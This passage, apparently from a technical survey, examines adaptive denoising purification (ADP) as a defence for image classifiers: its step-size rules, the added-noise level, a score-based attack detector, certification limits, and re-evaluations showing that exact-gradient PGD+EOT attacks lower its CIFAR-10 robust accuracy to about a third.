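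Yoon and colleagues may have used a similar schedule for a CIFAR-100 result without added noise, which they label only "det 0.08". Clean accuracy was 77.83%, two points below the classifier alone, but robust accuracy was only 43.21% even though the attacker ignored the purifier.

### The step size in an attack

An attacker who differentiates through ADP has to decide what to do about α, which depends on the image. The derivative of a single step is

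I + α∇s(x) + s(x)∇α(x)ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. Croce and colleagues left out the last term in their attack and treated α as a constant. When they included it, the attack didn't improve.

The omitted term affects only how far the image moves along s(x), so it may matter little. It might also be too unreliable to help, since computing it requires differentiating a ratio with a tiny denominator. Either way, the adaptive rule doesn't seem to protect ADP from gradient attacks. Yoon and colleagues had also assumed in their BPDA tests that the attacker knew the exact step sizes.

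### Steps from a fixed noise schedule

Song and Ermon's image generator takes the noise level σ from a fixed schedule, whereas ADP estimates it. At each level, the generator takes Langevin steps of size cσ², with the same constant c throughout. The score has a length of about √D/σ, so the deterministic part of a step has a length of cσ√D, and the fresh noise has a length of √(2c)σ√D. Both are proportional to σ, so their ratio is the same at every level. When the step is written in terms of the network's raw output instead of the score, its size is cσ, which has the same form as ADP's λσ_t.

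ADP could also use a schedule, because it adds the noise itself. An attack that shifts every value by 8/255 raises the total noise level only from 0.25 to 0.252, so the added noise level gives the right width for the first step to within 1%. A schedule would also halve the computation by removing the second network evaluation.

The noise level that a schedule assumes can drift from the actual level in the image. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a separate small network to measure the noise during image generation with two common schedules. The images consistently contained less noise than the schedules assumed, and the final pictures lost detail. A purifier on a fixed schedule could likewise take steps too large for the remaining noise and blur features that the classifier needs.

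### Measuring the size of the correction

Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2020), in *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser*, read the noise level directly from a blind denoiser's correction. Let f(y) be the denoised image minus the noisy image y. If the denoiser finds nearly all of the noise, f(y) is about as long as the noise, and

σ̂² = ‖f(y)‖²/D

estimates its variance. This takes no trial step and no division by a small difference. The update is

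y_t = y_{t−1} + h_t f(y_{t−1}) + γ_t z_t,

where h_t is the fraction of the correction to apply and γ_t controls the fresh noise z_t. Because f(y) shrinks as the image becomes cleaner, the steps shrink by themselves.

A constant h_t would remove the same percentage of the remaining noise at every step and never quite finish, which Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli compare to Zeno's paradox. To avoid this, they increase the fraction over time:

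h_t = h₀t / (1 + h₀(t − 1)).

They started with h₀ = 0.01 and reduced σ from 1 to 0.01. With a perfect denoiser and no fresh noise, this reduction would take 459 steps using a constant fraction of 1%, or 32 using the growing fraction. In their experiments without fresh noise, the process typically finished in fewer than 40 steps.

The next table applies several rules to ADP's starting noise of σ = 0.25. It assumes perfect denoising and, in the middle two rows, a raw output of constant length.

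| Rule | Noise removed by each step | σ after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| ADP's rule as derived | 5% of the remaining noise | 0.150 |
| Constant step size | 0.0125 | 0.125 |
| ADP's AugMix schedule | From 0.08 down to 0.0008 | 0.051 |
| Growing fraction, h₀ = 0.05 | From 5% up to 34% of the remaining noise | 0.021 |

Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli also use the estimated noise level to decide how much fresh noise to add:

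γ_t² = [(1 − βh_t)² − (1 − h_t)²] σ̂².

Here β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of each step's noise reduction to keep. With β = 1, the step adds no fresh noise, as in ADP. With β = 0, it adds enough to replace all the noise it removes, as in Langevin dynamics at a fixed noise level. With β = 0.5 and h_t = 0.05, a step adds noise of 0.22σ̂ and still lowers the total noise by 2.5%.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues later proved that the version with fresh noise generates images from approximately the right distribution. Their error bound grows without limit as the fresh noise goes to zero, so it gives no guarantee for deterministic steps like ADP's. Deterministic steps still worked in one of their tests, on artificial data with 2 effective dimensions out of 500. When the data filled 2 dimensions out of 2, the estimates of the noise level were poor and the process failed.

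The size of the correction wouldn't help ADP with its current network, because the length of NCSNv2's raw output is nearly constant. ADP would need a blind denoiser trained to predict the clean image, or a separate estimate of σ. *A statistical theory for blind denoising* (2026) mentions classical methods that estimate the noise from parts of a picture with little texture. With a blind denoiser in place of NCSNv2, even ADP's own trial step would behave as intended, because the correction f(y) shrinks in proportion to the distance from the clean image (the case q = 1). Each step would then remove 5% of the remaining noise, so ten steps would be too few unless λ were several times larger.

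## How much noise should be added first, and what does it do?

ADP adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 to an image before purifying it. Without this noise, the purifier resisted most of the attacks Yoon and colleagues tested but failed against one that estimates gradients through the whole system. They added the noise to stop that attack. The noise lowers clean accuracy from 90.60% to 86.14%.

### Why noise might remove an attack

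Yoon and colleagues give two reasons for adding noise. The noise drowns out the attacker's perturbation, which has to stay small. It also makes the image look more like the score network's training images, which all contained Gaussian noise.

On CIFAR-10, the noise is about eight times as long as the largest attack within the 8/255 limit (13.9 against 1.74). Adding such an attack to the noise increases the total length by only 0.11, which is less than the usual variation of 0.18 between draws of noise. A network that measured only the amount of noise in an image couldn't detect the attack.

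But comparing lengths makes the noise look more effective than it is, because the noise is spread over 3,072 directions and the attack lies along one. In that direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, and a full-strength attack is seven times as large. Anyone who knew the direction could measure along it and distinguish noisy attacked images from noisy clean ones, with about one mistake in 4,000. For an attack at the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, they would be wrong 16% of the time. So the noise can only make a full 8/255 attack harder for a network to pick up, not erase it.

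The second reason has a similar limit. Measured along the attack's own direction, the added noise brings a full attack from 55 standard deviations out to seven, which is still far outside the training data. ADP also clips the noisy image to the range from 0 to 1, while the score network trained on unclipped images. Clipping removes the noise from a completely black or white pixel value half the time, and reduces it about 5% of the time for a mid-grey one.

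Noise helps most against errors confined to a small range of inputs. In the earlier example with data points at −1 and +1, suppose the defended system correctly assigns inputs below 0 to the class of −1, except for a flaw between −0.7 and −0.6. Without noise, an attacker who moves −1 to −0.65 always fools it. With noise of σ = 0.5, the input lands in the flaw on only 8% of draws and above 0 on another 10%, so averaging over many draws gives the right answer. But if the attacker can move the input to +0.1, noise returns it below 0 on only 42% of draws, and averaging gives the wrong answer.

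### The median heuristic

Yoon and colleagues set the noise level with a rule that they borrowed from kernel methods:

σ = median distance between two images / √D.

Kernel methods compare data points with a function such as exp(−‖x − y‖²/ν²), where the bandwidth ν sets how close two points must be to count as similar. If ν is far too small, every point resembles only itself, and if it is far too large, all points look alike. Setting ν to the median distance between points is a convenient way to avoid both extremes. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017) write in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* that this rule is popular, although its origin is unclear and little theory explains why it works.

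In a purifier, the rule sets the length of the noise to about the distance between two typical photographs. Noise this large doesn't turn one photograph into another, because it points in a random direction. If two images are 13.9 apart and one receives noise of length 13.9, the noisy image is about 19.6 from the other image but only 13.9 from its own original.

The rule doesn't depend on the attack, so it gives the same σ for a limit of 2/255 as for 16/255. It also doesn't account for resolution. Doubling the width and height of images by repeating each pixel four times doubles both the distances between them and √D, so σ stays the same. But averaging each block of four pixels would halve the noise, so the larger images can tolerate twice as much. Cohen and colleagues likewise note that larger images allow stronger noise in randomized smoothing.

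It is also unclear how the rule led to 0.25. Song and Ermon put the median distance between CIFAR-10 training images at around 18, which gives σ = 0.32. Garreau and colleagues define the heuristic with an extra division by √2, which would give 0.23, but they note that some authors omit the division. Yoon and colleagues describe the version without the division and report 0.25 for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The difference matters because clean accuracy is five points lower at σ = 0.30 than at 0.25.

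### The best noise level depends on the attack

Yoon and colleagues measured ADP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at eight noise levels.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA+EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.35% | 66.94% | 6.08% |
| 0.10 | 93.09% | 87.13% | 41.06% |
| 0.15 | 90.36% | 86.34% | 57.73% |
| 0.20 | 86.80% | 85.74% | 67.36% |
| 0.25 | 86.14% | 83.93% | 70.01% |
| 0.30 | 80.98% | 78.89% | 69.06% |
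| 0.35 | 79.44% | 77.54% | 69.70% |
| 0.40 | 77.41% | 75.80% | 69.67% |

(Their main results give slightly lower figures for the attack on the classifier alone, 85.45% at σ = 0.10 and 80.24% at σ = 0.25, and they don't explain the difference.)

A defender who tested only with the attack on the classifier alone would choose σ = 0.10. Against BPDA+EOT, that choice gives 29 points less robust accuracy than σ = 0.25. A perturbation designed for the classifier alone may push the image into a small region that the classifier gets wrong, and a little noise is enough to move it out. BPDA+EOT averages over the noise to look for perturbations that work on most draws, and those take more noise to disrupt.

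Under BPDA+EOT, robust accuracy levels off from σ = 0.25 because two effects cancel. As the noise increases, ADP classifies fewer clean images correctly, but a larger share of those images stay correctly classified under attack (44% at σ = 0.10, 81% at 0.25 and 90% at 0.40). Robust accuracies at the four noise levels from 0.25 upwards are within one point of each other, so the main argument for 0.25 is that it has the highest clean accuracy of the four.

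A better attack would probably change the last column. Yoon and colleagues used 15 noise draws per attack step. At σ = 0.25, robust accuracy was 76.46% with one draw, 70.01% with 15 and 67.60% with 50, so accuracy was still falling as draws were added. Gradients probably vary more from draw to draw when the noise is stronger, in which case using 15 draws at every noise level would make the high levels look better than they are.

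The attack may also have had the wrong objective. Let p_i be the probability that the defence gives to the correct class on draw i, out of m draws. An attacker can maximise either of these:

- the average loss, −(1/m) Σ log p_i
- the loss of the average prediction, −log((1/m) Σ p_i)

ADP averages probabilities over random draws, so an attacker should maximise the loss of the average prediction, whose gradient weights all draws equally. The gradient of the average of the per-draw losses instead weights each draw in proportion to 1/p_i, where p_i is the probability of the correct class on draw i. If p_i is 0.9 on one draw and 0.01 on another, the weights are about 1.1 and 100, so nearly all the weight goes to a draw on which the defence has already failed.

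Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, consider it crucial whether an attack on a smoothed classifier targets the average loss or the average prediction. They note that Cohen and colleagues had found attacks on the average loss ineffective. Their own attack on the average prediction was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base classifier when it used a single noise draw, but it became stronger with more draws, with little improvement beyond about 128. Yoon and colleagues write that they took the expected loss over the 15 noisy inputs, which appears to be the less effective choice.

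The sweep did not use exact gradients through the purifier. More noise worked better against the stronger of the two attacks, so the best noise level against an even stronger attack might be above 0.25, but these figures don't show whether it is.

### The purifier without noise

Yoon and colleagues compared the purifier with and without the added noise, and used EOT in the gradient-based attacks on the noisy version.

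| Attack | No added noise | σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.60% | 86.14% |
| BPDA | 76.87% | 70.01% |
| Joint attack with the score | 80.81% | 70.61% |
| Joint attack with the full purifier | 80.58% | 78.39% |
| SPSA | 47.6% | 80.80% |

The two joint attacks combine the classifier's gradient with a direction from the purifier. One uses the score network's output at the current image, and the other uses the total change the purifier makes to the image.

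Without added noise, the purifier's accuracy is 76.87% under BPDA but only 47.6% under SPSA, so its true robust accuracy is at most 47.6%. Because SPSA is a black-box attack, its much greater success suggests that BPDA is following bad gradients.

In the sweep, adding noise with σ = 0.05 apparently reduces accuracy under BPDA from 76.87% to 6.08%. Probably the purifier without noise was already weak and BPDA failed to find the adversarial examples, since so little noise is unlikely to destroy 70 points of real robustness. Averaging over noise draws smooths the gradient, so a little noise can help the attacker more than the defender. The two versions also use different step rules, which may account for part of the gap.

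With noise, SPSA becomes the weakest attack in the table. It depends on small differences between two measured losses, and fresh noise in each measurement probably hides them. The 80.80% against SPSA therefore doesn't show that ADP is safe from attackers who can only query it.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that noise generally improves robust accuracy. In three of the four comparisons, accuracy under attack is lower with noise, although EOT makes the attacks on the noisy version stronger. The worst result for each version is better evidence for noise, since it limits robust accuracy to at most 47.6% without noise and about 70% with it.

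### Using the score to detect attacks

ADP could add much less noise to clean images if it could identify them. Yoon and colleagues test for clean images using the length of the score network's raw output, ‖s(x)‖, which should be around 55 on images with Gaussian noise and shorter on clean ones. An attack disturbs an image's fine detail much as noise does, so it usually makes the output longer.

ADP treats an image above a threshold of 25 as attacked and adds the full noise of σ = 0.25. An image below the threshold gets one fifth of that, σ = 0.05. The reported clean accuracy rises from 86.14% to 95.74%, and robust accuracy under BPDA+EOT is 69.85%, almost the same as with full noise for every image.

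The clean accuracy of 95.74% is difficult to reconcile with the noise sweep, in which adding noise with σ = 0.05 to every image gives 93.35% and σ = 0.25 gives less. A mixture of the two noise levels could reach 95.74% only if the images given the stronger noise happened to be ones it helped. The figure is almost equal to the classifier's 95.80% with no purifier. Yoon and colleagues write elsewhere that detection avoids unnecessary purification of natural images, so in this test they may have passed most clean images straight to the classifier.

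Results on the damaged images of CIFAR-10-C suggest that the test detects noise in particular. With the two-level scheme, accuracy on images with Gaussian noise was 84.86%, compared with 84.87% when every image got the full noise, so nearly all of them must have been above the threshold. Accuracy on foggy images rose from 62.99% to 76.47%, presumably because many of them got the weaker noise. On images with glass blur it fell from 66.19% to 58.68%. Blur removes fine detail, so the test may classify these images as clean even though the full noise would have helped.

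The more serious problem is that an attacker can also aim for a low score norm. The joint attack with the score does this by repeating

x_{i+1} = Π( x_i + α [ ½ sign s(x_i) + ½ sign ∇L(g(x_i), y) ] )

with α = 2/255. The first term follows the score towards more probable images, and the second raises the classifier's loss. Where the two signs agree, a pixel value moves by 2/255. Where they disagree, it stays where it is. The attack therefore changes only those values where fooling the classifier and looking clean require the same change.

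The joint attack was slightly weaker than BPDA+EOT against ADP with full noise on every image, but its main use is against the detector. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that attacked images usually have higher score norms than clean ones "except for joint attacks". If a jointly attacked image passes as clean, it gets noise of σ = 0.05, and at that level ADP's accuracy under BPDA+EOT is 6.08%.

The two-level scheme's robust accuracy is reported only for BPDA+EOT, which isn't designed to lower the norm. An attacker would have to keep the norm below 25 and fool the weaker defence with the same perturbation, which is harder than doing either alone. Robust accuracy could therefore stay above 6%, but the 69.85% doesn't show by how much. Stronger attacks on the detector than the joint attack also seem possible. The joint attack follows the score, which lowers the norm only indirectly, and takes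 the classifier's gradient at the unpurified image. An attacker could instead penalise the norm directly and use gradients that account for the purifier.

### Setting the noise for each image

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the two noise levels with a continuous scale. It works with diffusion purifiers, which set the amount of noise by the number of forward-process steps, t*. DiffPure, for example, uses 100 steps for every CIFAR-10 image. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier mistook a purified dog for a frog after 100 steps but classified it correctly after 60. In another, 100 steps were too few to remove the attack.

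Their method also measures the score norm. When they attacked a batch of CIFAR-10 images with limits from 0 to 8/255, the norm grew with the size of the perturbation. However, their score network takes the noise level as an input, and the norm depends on which level they choose. They therefore average the score over many levels,

EPS(x) = E_t[∇ log p_t(x)], with t drawn uniformly between 0 and 20,

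and use its length, n(x) = ‖EPS(x)‖. EPS stands for expected perturbation score, a quantity that other researchers had introduced to detect attacks.

Sun and colleagues tried two ways of turning n(x) into a number of noise steps. The linear rule is

t(x) = t* (n(x) − n_min)/(n_max − n_min) + b,

where n_min and n_max are the smallest and largest norms among 5,000 clean reference images and the image itself. The other rule is a smooth curve that levels off at both ends:

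t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(n(x) − μ)/τ)).

Here μ is the average norm of the clean reference images, and τ is 20. The constant b allows some images to receive more noise than they would at the original t*.

With t* = 100 and b = 0, the curve assigns 50 steps to an image whose norm equals the clean average. An image 20 above the average gets 73 steps, one 40 above gets 88, and one 20 below gets 27. So when b = 0, every image gets less noise than the original purifier would add.

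Sun and colleagues added the method to three diffusion purifiers: DiffPure, GDMP (which purifies in several rounds), and the purifier of Lee and Kim, which increases the noise each round. The table shows accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images with a WideResNet-28-10 and the smooth curve. The attack was PGD+EOT at the 8/255 limit, with 200 steps and 20 noise draws per step.

| Purifier | Clean, fixed noise | Clean, noise per image | Robust, fixed noise | Robust, noise per image |
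|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.71% | 93.29% | 47.98% | 48.63% |
| GDMP | 92.45% | 94.08% | 36.72% | 40.95% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.10% | 93.55% | 56.05% | 56.45% |

The improvement in clean accuracy is convincing for both DiffPure and Lee and Kim's purifier. DiffPure classified about 18 more of the 512 clean images correctly, and the results varied by less than a point between runs. Its gain in robust accuracy was only about three images, which could easily be chance. Only GDMP became clearly more robust. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, robust accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.8 points and clean accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5.

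With the linear rule, clean accuracy rose by a similar amount, but robust accuracy fell for all three purifiers, by up to 2.3 points. This is possibly because one clean reference image with an unusually high norm stretches the whole scale, so most attacked images get much less noise than t*. Using the norm at a single noise level instead of the average also lowered robust accuracy for all three purifiers. The method modestly increased DiffPure's computation time per CIFAR-10 image, from 3.9 to 4.5 seconds.

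The evaluation has the same gap as that of ADP's detector. At each step, the attack calculates how much noise the current image will receive, then treats that amount as fixed when it computes the gradient, so the gradient doesn't direct it to lower the score norm. An attacker who brought the norm down to the clean average would roughly halve the noise, and could reduce it further. Sun and colleagues call their attack adaptive, and it runs the complete defence, but they don't report one that targets the norm. The attack also uses gradients from a shortened version of the purifier. Until someone tries an attack on the norm, the robust accuracies with noise set per image are less certain than those with fixed noise.

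### Does the noise give ADP a guarantee?

Because ADP adds Gaussian noise and averages the results, Yoon and colleagues also present it as a randomized smoothing classifier. Unlike denoised smoothing, ADP takes several cleaning steps on each noisy copy. They compare it with the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues and Salman and colleagues, which were trained directly on noisy images. Salman and colleagues also used adversarial training.

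| Noise σ | ADP | Cohen and colleagues | Salman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 93% | 81% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 75% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 65% | 68% |
| 1.0 | 27% | 47% | 50% |

Yoon and colleagues label these figures "robust accuracy" in the table's caption but "standard accuracy" in the text beside it. The text must be right, because 81% is too high to be a certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 or beyond. Salman and colleagues give 61% as the best certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues reached at 0.25 with any noise level. ADP's 86% also matches its clean accuracy at σ = 0.25. The table therefore shows how well each system classifies noisy copies of unattacked images. ADP is better at this when the noise is weak and worse when it is strong.

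Yoon and colleagues estimated certified accuracy separately, with 100 noise draws for each of 100 test images. They conclude that ADP beats Cohen and colleagues' classifier at σ = 0.12 and is comparable at σ = 0.25. With only 100 images, a measured accuracy of 86% has a margin of error of about seven points. Cohen and colleagues certified the full CIFAR-10 test set, with 100,000 draws per image.

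The small number of draws also limits the radius. If all n draws agree on a class, one can conclude with confidence 1 − α that its probability is at least α^(1/n). By the radius formula for smoothing, the largest radius that anyone can certify is then

R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For 100 draws at 99.9% confidence, the probability is at least 0.933 and the radius is at most 1.5σ. This maximum radius is 0.18 at σ = 0.12 and about 0.37 at σ = 0.25, far below the 1.74 needed to cover every attack within the 8/255 limit. Salman and colleagues point out that dividing a radius by √D gives the ℓ∞ limit it covers, which is 1.7/255 at σ = 0.25.

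Taking more draws would increase the radius only slowly. With 100,000 draws, the largest radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.95, which covers an ℓ∞ limit of 4.4/255. Reaching a radius of 1.74 at the same σ would take about four trillion draws, all with the same result. The alternative is to raise σ to at least 0.46, which would reach 1.74 with 100,000 draws, but at σ = 0.5 ADP is already less accurate than both of the other methods, even before certification.

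The other two methods do have weak guarantees at this distance. At a radius of 1.75, Cohen and colleagues certified 10% of CIFAR-10 test images and Salman and colleagues certified 24%. For the much smaller ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, which needs a radius of 0.435, Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% with a clean accuracy of 86.2%. ADP has almost the same clean accuracy at σ = 0.25, but 100 draws are too few to certify any image at that radius.

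ADP normally draws noise only ten times. Cohen and colleagues' procedure for predicting without a radius abstains unless it can identify the most frequent class with enough confidence. At 99.9% confidence, it needs at least 11 draws, even if they all agree, so with ADP's ten it would abstain on every image.

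## How robust is it when the attacker can differentiate the whole defence?

When the attacker uses exact gradients through the purifier, ADP classifies about 34% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at the 8/255 limit. Yoon and colleagues had reported 69.71% after 100 steps of BPDA+EOT, which did more damage to ADP in their tests than the joint attacks or SPSA. A separate BPDA+EOT test with more noise draws left 67.60%. The best adversarially trained classifier in their main results had 64.08%, so ADP appeared to be almost six points ahead. (One sentence in their paper describes the limit as an ℓ2 ball, but the tables and attack formulas use the ℓ∞ norm.)

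Their list of attacks begins with a full-gradient attack, but neither the main results table nor the appendix gives a robust accuracy for it. The closest attack they report on is "one-step unrolling" in the appendix, which differentiates through the classifier and a single purification step. They plot the score norms of the resulting images but don't say how often the attack succeeded. As on CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained classifiers were attacked with exact gradients and ADP wasn't, so ADP's lead over them is doubtful.

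### Three re-evaluations

Croce and colleagues noted that an attacker doesn't need BPDA against ADP, because ADP consists only of passes through two differentiable networks. They attacked 1,000 test images with APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. They used only ten steps but averaged the gradient over 200 noise draws at each step. ADP's accuracy on these images fell from 86.9% to 33.7%.

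Lee and Kim used ordinary PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step on 512 images, and measured 33.48%. They also ran BPDA and AutoAttack on ADP. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a different purifier, tested ADP with a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16. It also used PGD with exact gradients, 200 steps and 20 draws.

| Evaluation | Attack | Gradient through the purifier | Steps × draws | Robust accuracy |
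|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | BPDA+EOT | Identity | 100 × 15 | 69.71% |
| Lee and Kim | BPDA+EOT | Identity | 100 × 20 | 66.91% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Exact | 100 × 20 | 59.53% |
| Croce and colleagues | APGD+EOT | Exact, with step sizes held constant | 10 × 200 | 33.7% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD+EOT | Exact | 200 × 20 | 33.48% |
| Lee and Kim, larger classifier | PGD+EOT | Exact | 200 × 20 | 37.11% |
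| Li and colleagues, larger classifier | PGD+EOT | Exact | 200 × 20 | 37.65% |

The main difference between the attacks is the direction in which each step moved the image. A faulty copy of ADP can't explain the drop, because Lee and Kim's version had 85.66% clean accuracy, close to the original 86.14%, and did almost as well under BPDA as Yoon and colleagues had reported. A bigger attack budget can't explain it either. Croce and colleagues averaged 2,000 gradients per image, and the 100-step BPDA attack in the original paper used 1,500.

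The agreement between 33.7% and 33.48% is partly luck, because the choice of images alone gives a margin of error of about three points with 1,000 images and about four with 512. But three groups wrote their own attacks, and all found that ADP still classifies between a third and two fifths of the attacked images correctly.

ADP's ten denoising steps are few enough to differentiate directly. Memory limits the number of steps, and Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 into a 40-gigabyte graphics processor, which is enough for ADP but not for DiffPure's 100 steps. The attacker can process the noise draws one after another, so using more of them takes more time but no extra memory.

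Yoon and colleagues had worried that repeated passes through the network might spoil the gradient. This is unlikely over ten steps, because even if each step halved the gradient, about a thousandth of it would remain, and PGD does not depend on its magnitude. Halving the gradient at each of the 1,500 steps in *Stochastic Security* would make it too small for a computer to represent.

The attack still takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues calculate that attacking one image protected by DiffPure takes 400,000 evaluations of the diffusion network (200 attack steps, with 20 draws per step and 100 denoising steps per draw). ADP uses ten denoising steps, so the same attack takes 40,000 evaluations, not counting those that set the step sizes.

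### Why the identity approximation misled

If the attacker treats the step sizes as constants, the derivative of one purification run is the product

J_f = (I + α_{T−1}∇s(x_{T−1})) ⋯ (I + α₀∇s(x₀)).

BPDA replaces this product with the identity matrix I. The approximation fails because a denoiser removes some changes almost completely and lets others through. If the purifier shrank every direction by the same amount, J_f would be a multiple of I, and the replacement would preserve the sign of the gradient, which is all that PGD uses.

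Suppose a purifier replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average. At the purified image, the classifier's loss rises by 3 for each unit added to the first pixel and falls by 1 for each unit added to the second. An attacker using BPDA therefore raises the first pixel and lowers the second by one unit each, and expects the loss to rise by 4. But the average hasn't changed, so the purifier returns the same image and the loss doesn't rise.

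The exact gradient, J_fᵀ(3, −1) = (1, 1), accounts for the averaging, so the attacker raises both pixels. Their average then rises by one unit, and the loss rises by 3 − 1 = 2. This is a smaller gain than BPDA predicted, but the change survives purification.

A score network learns to remove pixel-level grain and keep broader patterns, though it does more than average neighbouring pixels. An attacker who ignores this presumably uses much of the 8/255 limit on grain that ADP then removes.

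Running BPDA for more steps doesn't correct the error in its gradients. When Yoon and colleagues went from 40 steps to 100, robust accuracy fell by only 0.30 points, probably because the attack had converged on the best perturbation for the wrong derivative. An attack that stops improving is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless its gradients are correct.

DISCO, a purifier that predicts the clean colour of each pixel from its surroundings, did worse than ADP when Lee and Kim differentiated the whole defence. Its robust accuracy fell from 47.18% under BPDA to 0%.

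### Why AutoAttack did less damage

ADP's robust accuracy was 59.53% under AutoAttack, although Lee and Kim gave that attack exact gradients too. They used the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, with 20 noise draws per step. Li and colleagues, also using exact gradients, found a similar gap on DiffPure, which had 62.70% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 42.2% under PGD+EOT.

Li and colleagues suggest that the defence's randomness interferes with AutoAttack's automatic choice of step size. APGD, its main component, halves the step when the loss stops rising. This is sensible against a deterministic classifier, where a stalled loss usually means that the steps are too large. Against ADP, each measured loss depends partly on the noise drawn. A single draw can produce an unusually high loss that later steps fail to exceed, and APGD then shortens its steps while it could still make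 progress. PGD with a constant step size avoids this problem because it never shortens its steps.

Croce and colleagues also used APGD but reached 33.7%, so its step-size rule can work against ADP. They averaged 200 draws instead of 20, which cuts the noise in the measured loss to about a third. Their attack also ran for only ten steps, which left little time for the step size to shrink.

AutoAttack can also overstate the robustness of a random defence because it stops too early. Croce and colleagues note that it doesn't try to make a wrong answer more confident once it has found one, and that it returns the original image if the defence already misclassifies it. With a random defence, either event may depend on a single draw. Suppose an attacked image fools the defence on 40% of runs. AutoAttack may succeed on one of those runs and stop, but the defence will still classify the image correctly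 on 60% of later runs. PGD+EOT would have kept searching for an image that fools the defence on nearly every run.

### Diffusion purifiers under the same attacks

Lee and Kim ran these attacks on DiffPure and GDMP as well. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier.

| Purifier | Clean | BPDA | AutoAttack | PGD+EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 85.66% | 66.91% | 59.53% | 33.48% |
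| DiffPure | 90.07% | 81.45% | 63.60% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 89.96% | 75.59% | Not reported | 24.06% |

The PGD+EOT figures for DiffPure and GDMP rely on approximate gradients, because the full processes were too long for Lee and Kim to differentiate. They used a shorter surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. For DiffPure, the attacker differentiated 20 steps instead of 100 and then tested the resulting images on the full defence.

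DiffPure's developers used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving another differential equation backwards and so avoids storing every step. The method is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate. With adjoint gradients, PGD+EOT left DiffPure with 74.38% robust accuracy, almost 28 points more than with the surrogate. Li and colleagues later used checkpointing to compute DiffPure's full gradient and measured 45.83%, close to the surrogate result.

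BPDA doesn't even rank the purifiers correctly. It puts GDMP nearly nine points above ADP, while PGD+EOT puts it more than nine points below. GDMP uses guidance, which pulls the image back towards the input during purification to preserve its content. Lee and Kim compared three versions of it:

| Guidance | Clean | BPDA | PGD+EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Towards similar pixel values | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
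| Towards similar image structure | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Guidance removes most of the protection, probably because it pulls the result towards an input that contains the attack. This doesn't show up under BPDA, where all three versions look equally robust and guidance seems to improve clean accuracy without reducing robustness.

This casts doubt on the design choices that Yoon and colleagues tested with BPDA. Their evidence for training with DSM, dropping the Langevin noise and setting σ to 0.25 comes largely from BPDA attacks, as does ADP's lead of nearly 15 points over the energy-based purifier in *Stochastic Security*. Those choices may still be right, but BPDA is a poor way to check them because it doesn't distinguish 38% from 7%.

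Lee and Kim also tested a purifier similar in design to ADP. They replaced DiffPure's random denoising with the probability-flow ODE, a deterministic process that gives images the same distribution at each noise level. With ten steps and noise added only at the start, this purifier had 35.96% robust accuracy under PGD with full gradients. That is within about two and a half points of ADP, which uses a different network and chooses step sizes differently. So ADP's low result doesn't seem to be caused by its adaptive steps.

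### What protection remains

Without a purifier, the classifier that ADP protects has a robust accuracy of 0% at the 8/255 limit. With ADP, it classifies about a third of attacked images correctly, and neither network was trained on attacks. Croce and colleagues tested eight other defences, and none raised robust accuracy as much. Five of those eight were added to an adversarially trained classifier, and none of the five made it more robust. The other three raised robust accuracy by less than six points each, one of them at a limit of only 2/255.

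ADP does much better against small ℓ2 perturbations. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, Lee and Kim measured 73.32% accuracy under PGD+EOT, about 12 points below its clean accuracy.

The best argument for ADP is that it protects against more than one kind of perturbation. Li and colleagues compared it with classifiers trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. They attacked each system within three limits: 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, 12 in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) and 1 in the ℓ2 norm. Every system in the table uses a WideResNet-70-16, and the adversarially trained model is the one with the highest ℓ∞ accuracy in their comparison.

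| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.02% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ADP | 87.93% | 37.65% | 36.87% | 57.81% |
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ attacks | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |

Adversarial training is far more accurate than ADP under the attack used in training, but ADP is about four times as accurate under the ℓ1 attack and twice as accurate under the ℓ2 attack. The comparison would be less favourable to ADP if the classifier had been trained on all three attacks. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack on the adversarially trained model and PGD+EOT on ADP, which is reasonable because each is the stronger attack against that type of defence.

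ADP is hard to recommend to someone who mainly fears ℓ∞ attacks and can retrain the classifier. The best RobustBench model in Bunzel's collection has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, more than twice ADP's. It also has higher clean accuracy and needs only one pass per image.

ADP doesn't close the gap against attackers who lack access to its internals. Li and colleagues ran three attacks that only query the defended system and one that transfers adversarial images made against the undefended classifier.

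| Defence | RayS | Square Attack | SPSA | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 74.22% | 72.17% | 68.55% | 84.28% |
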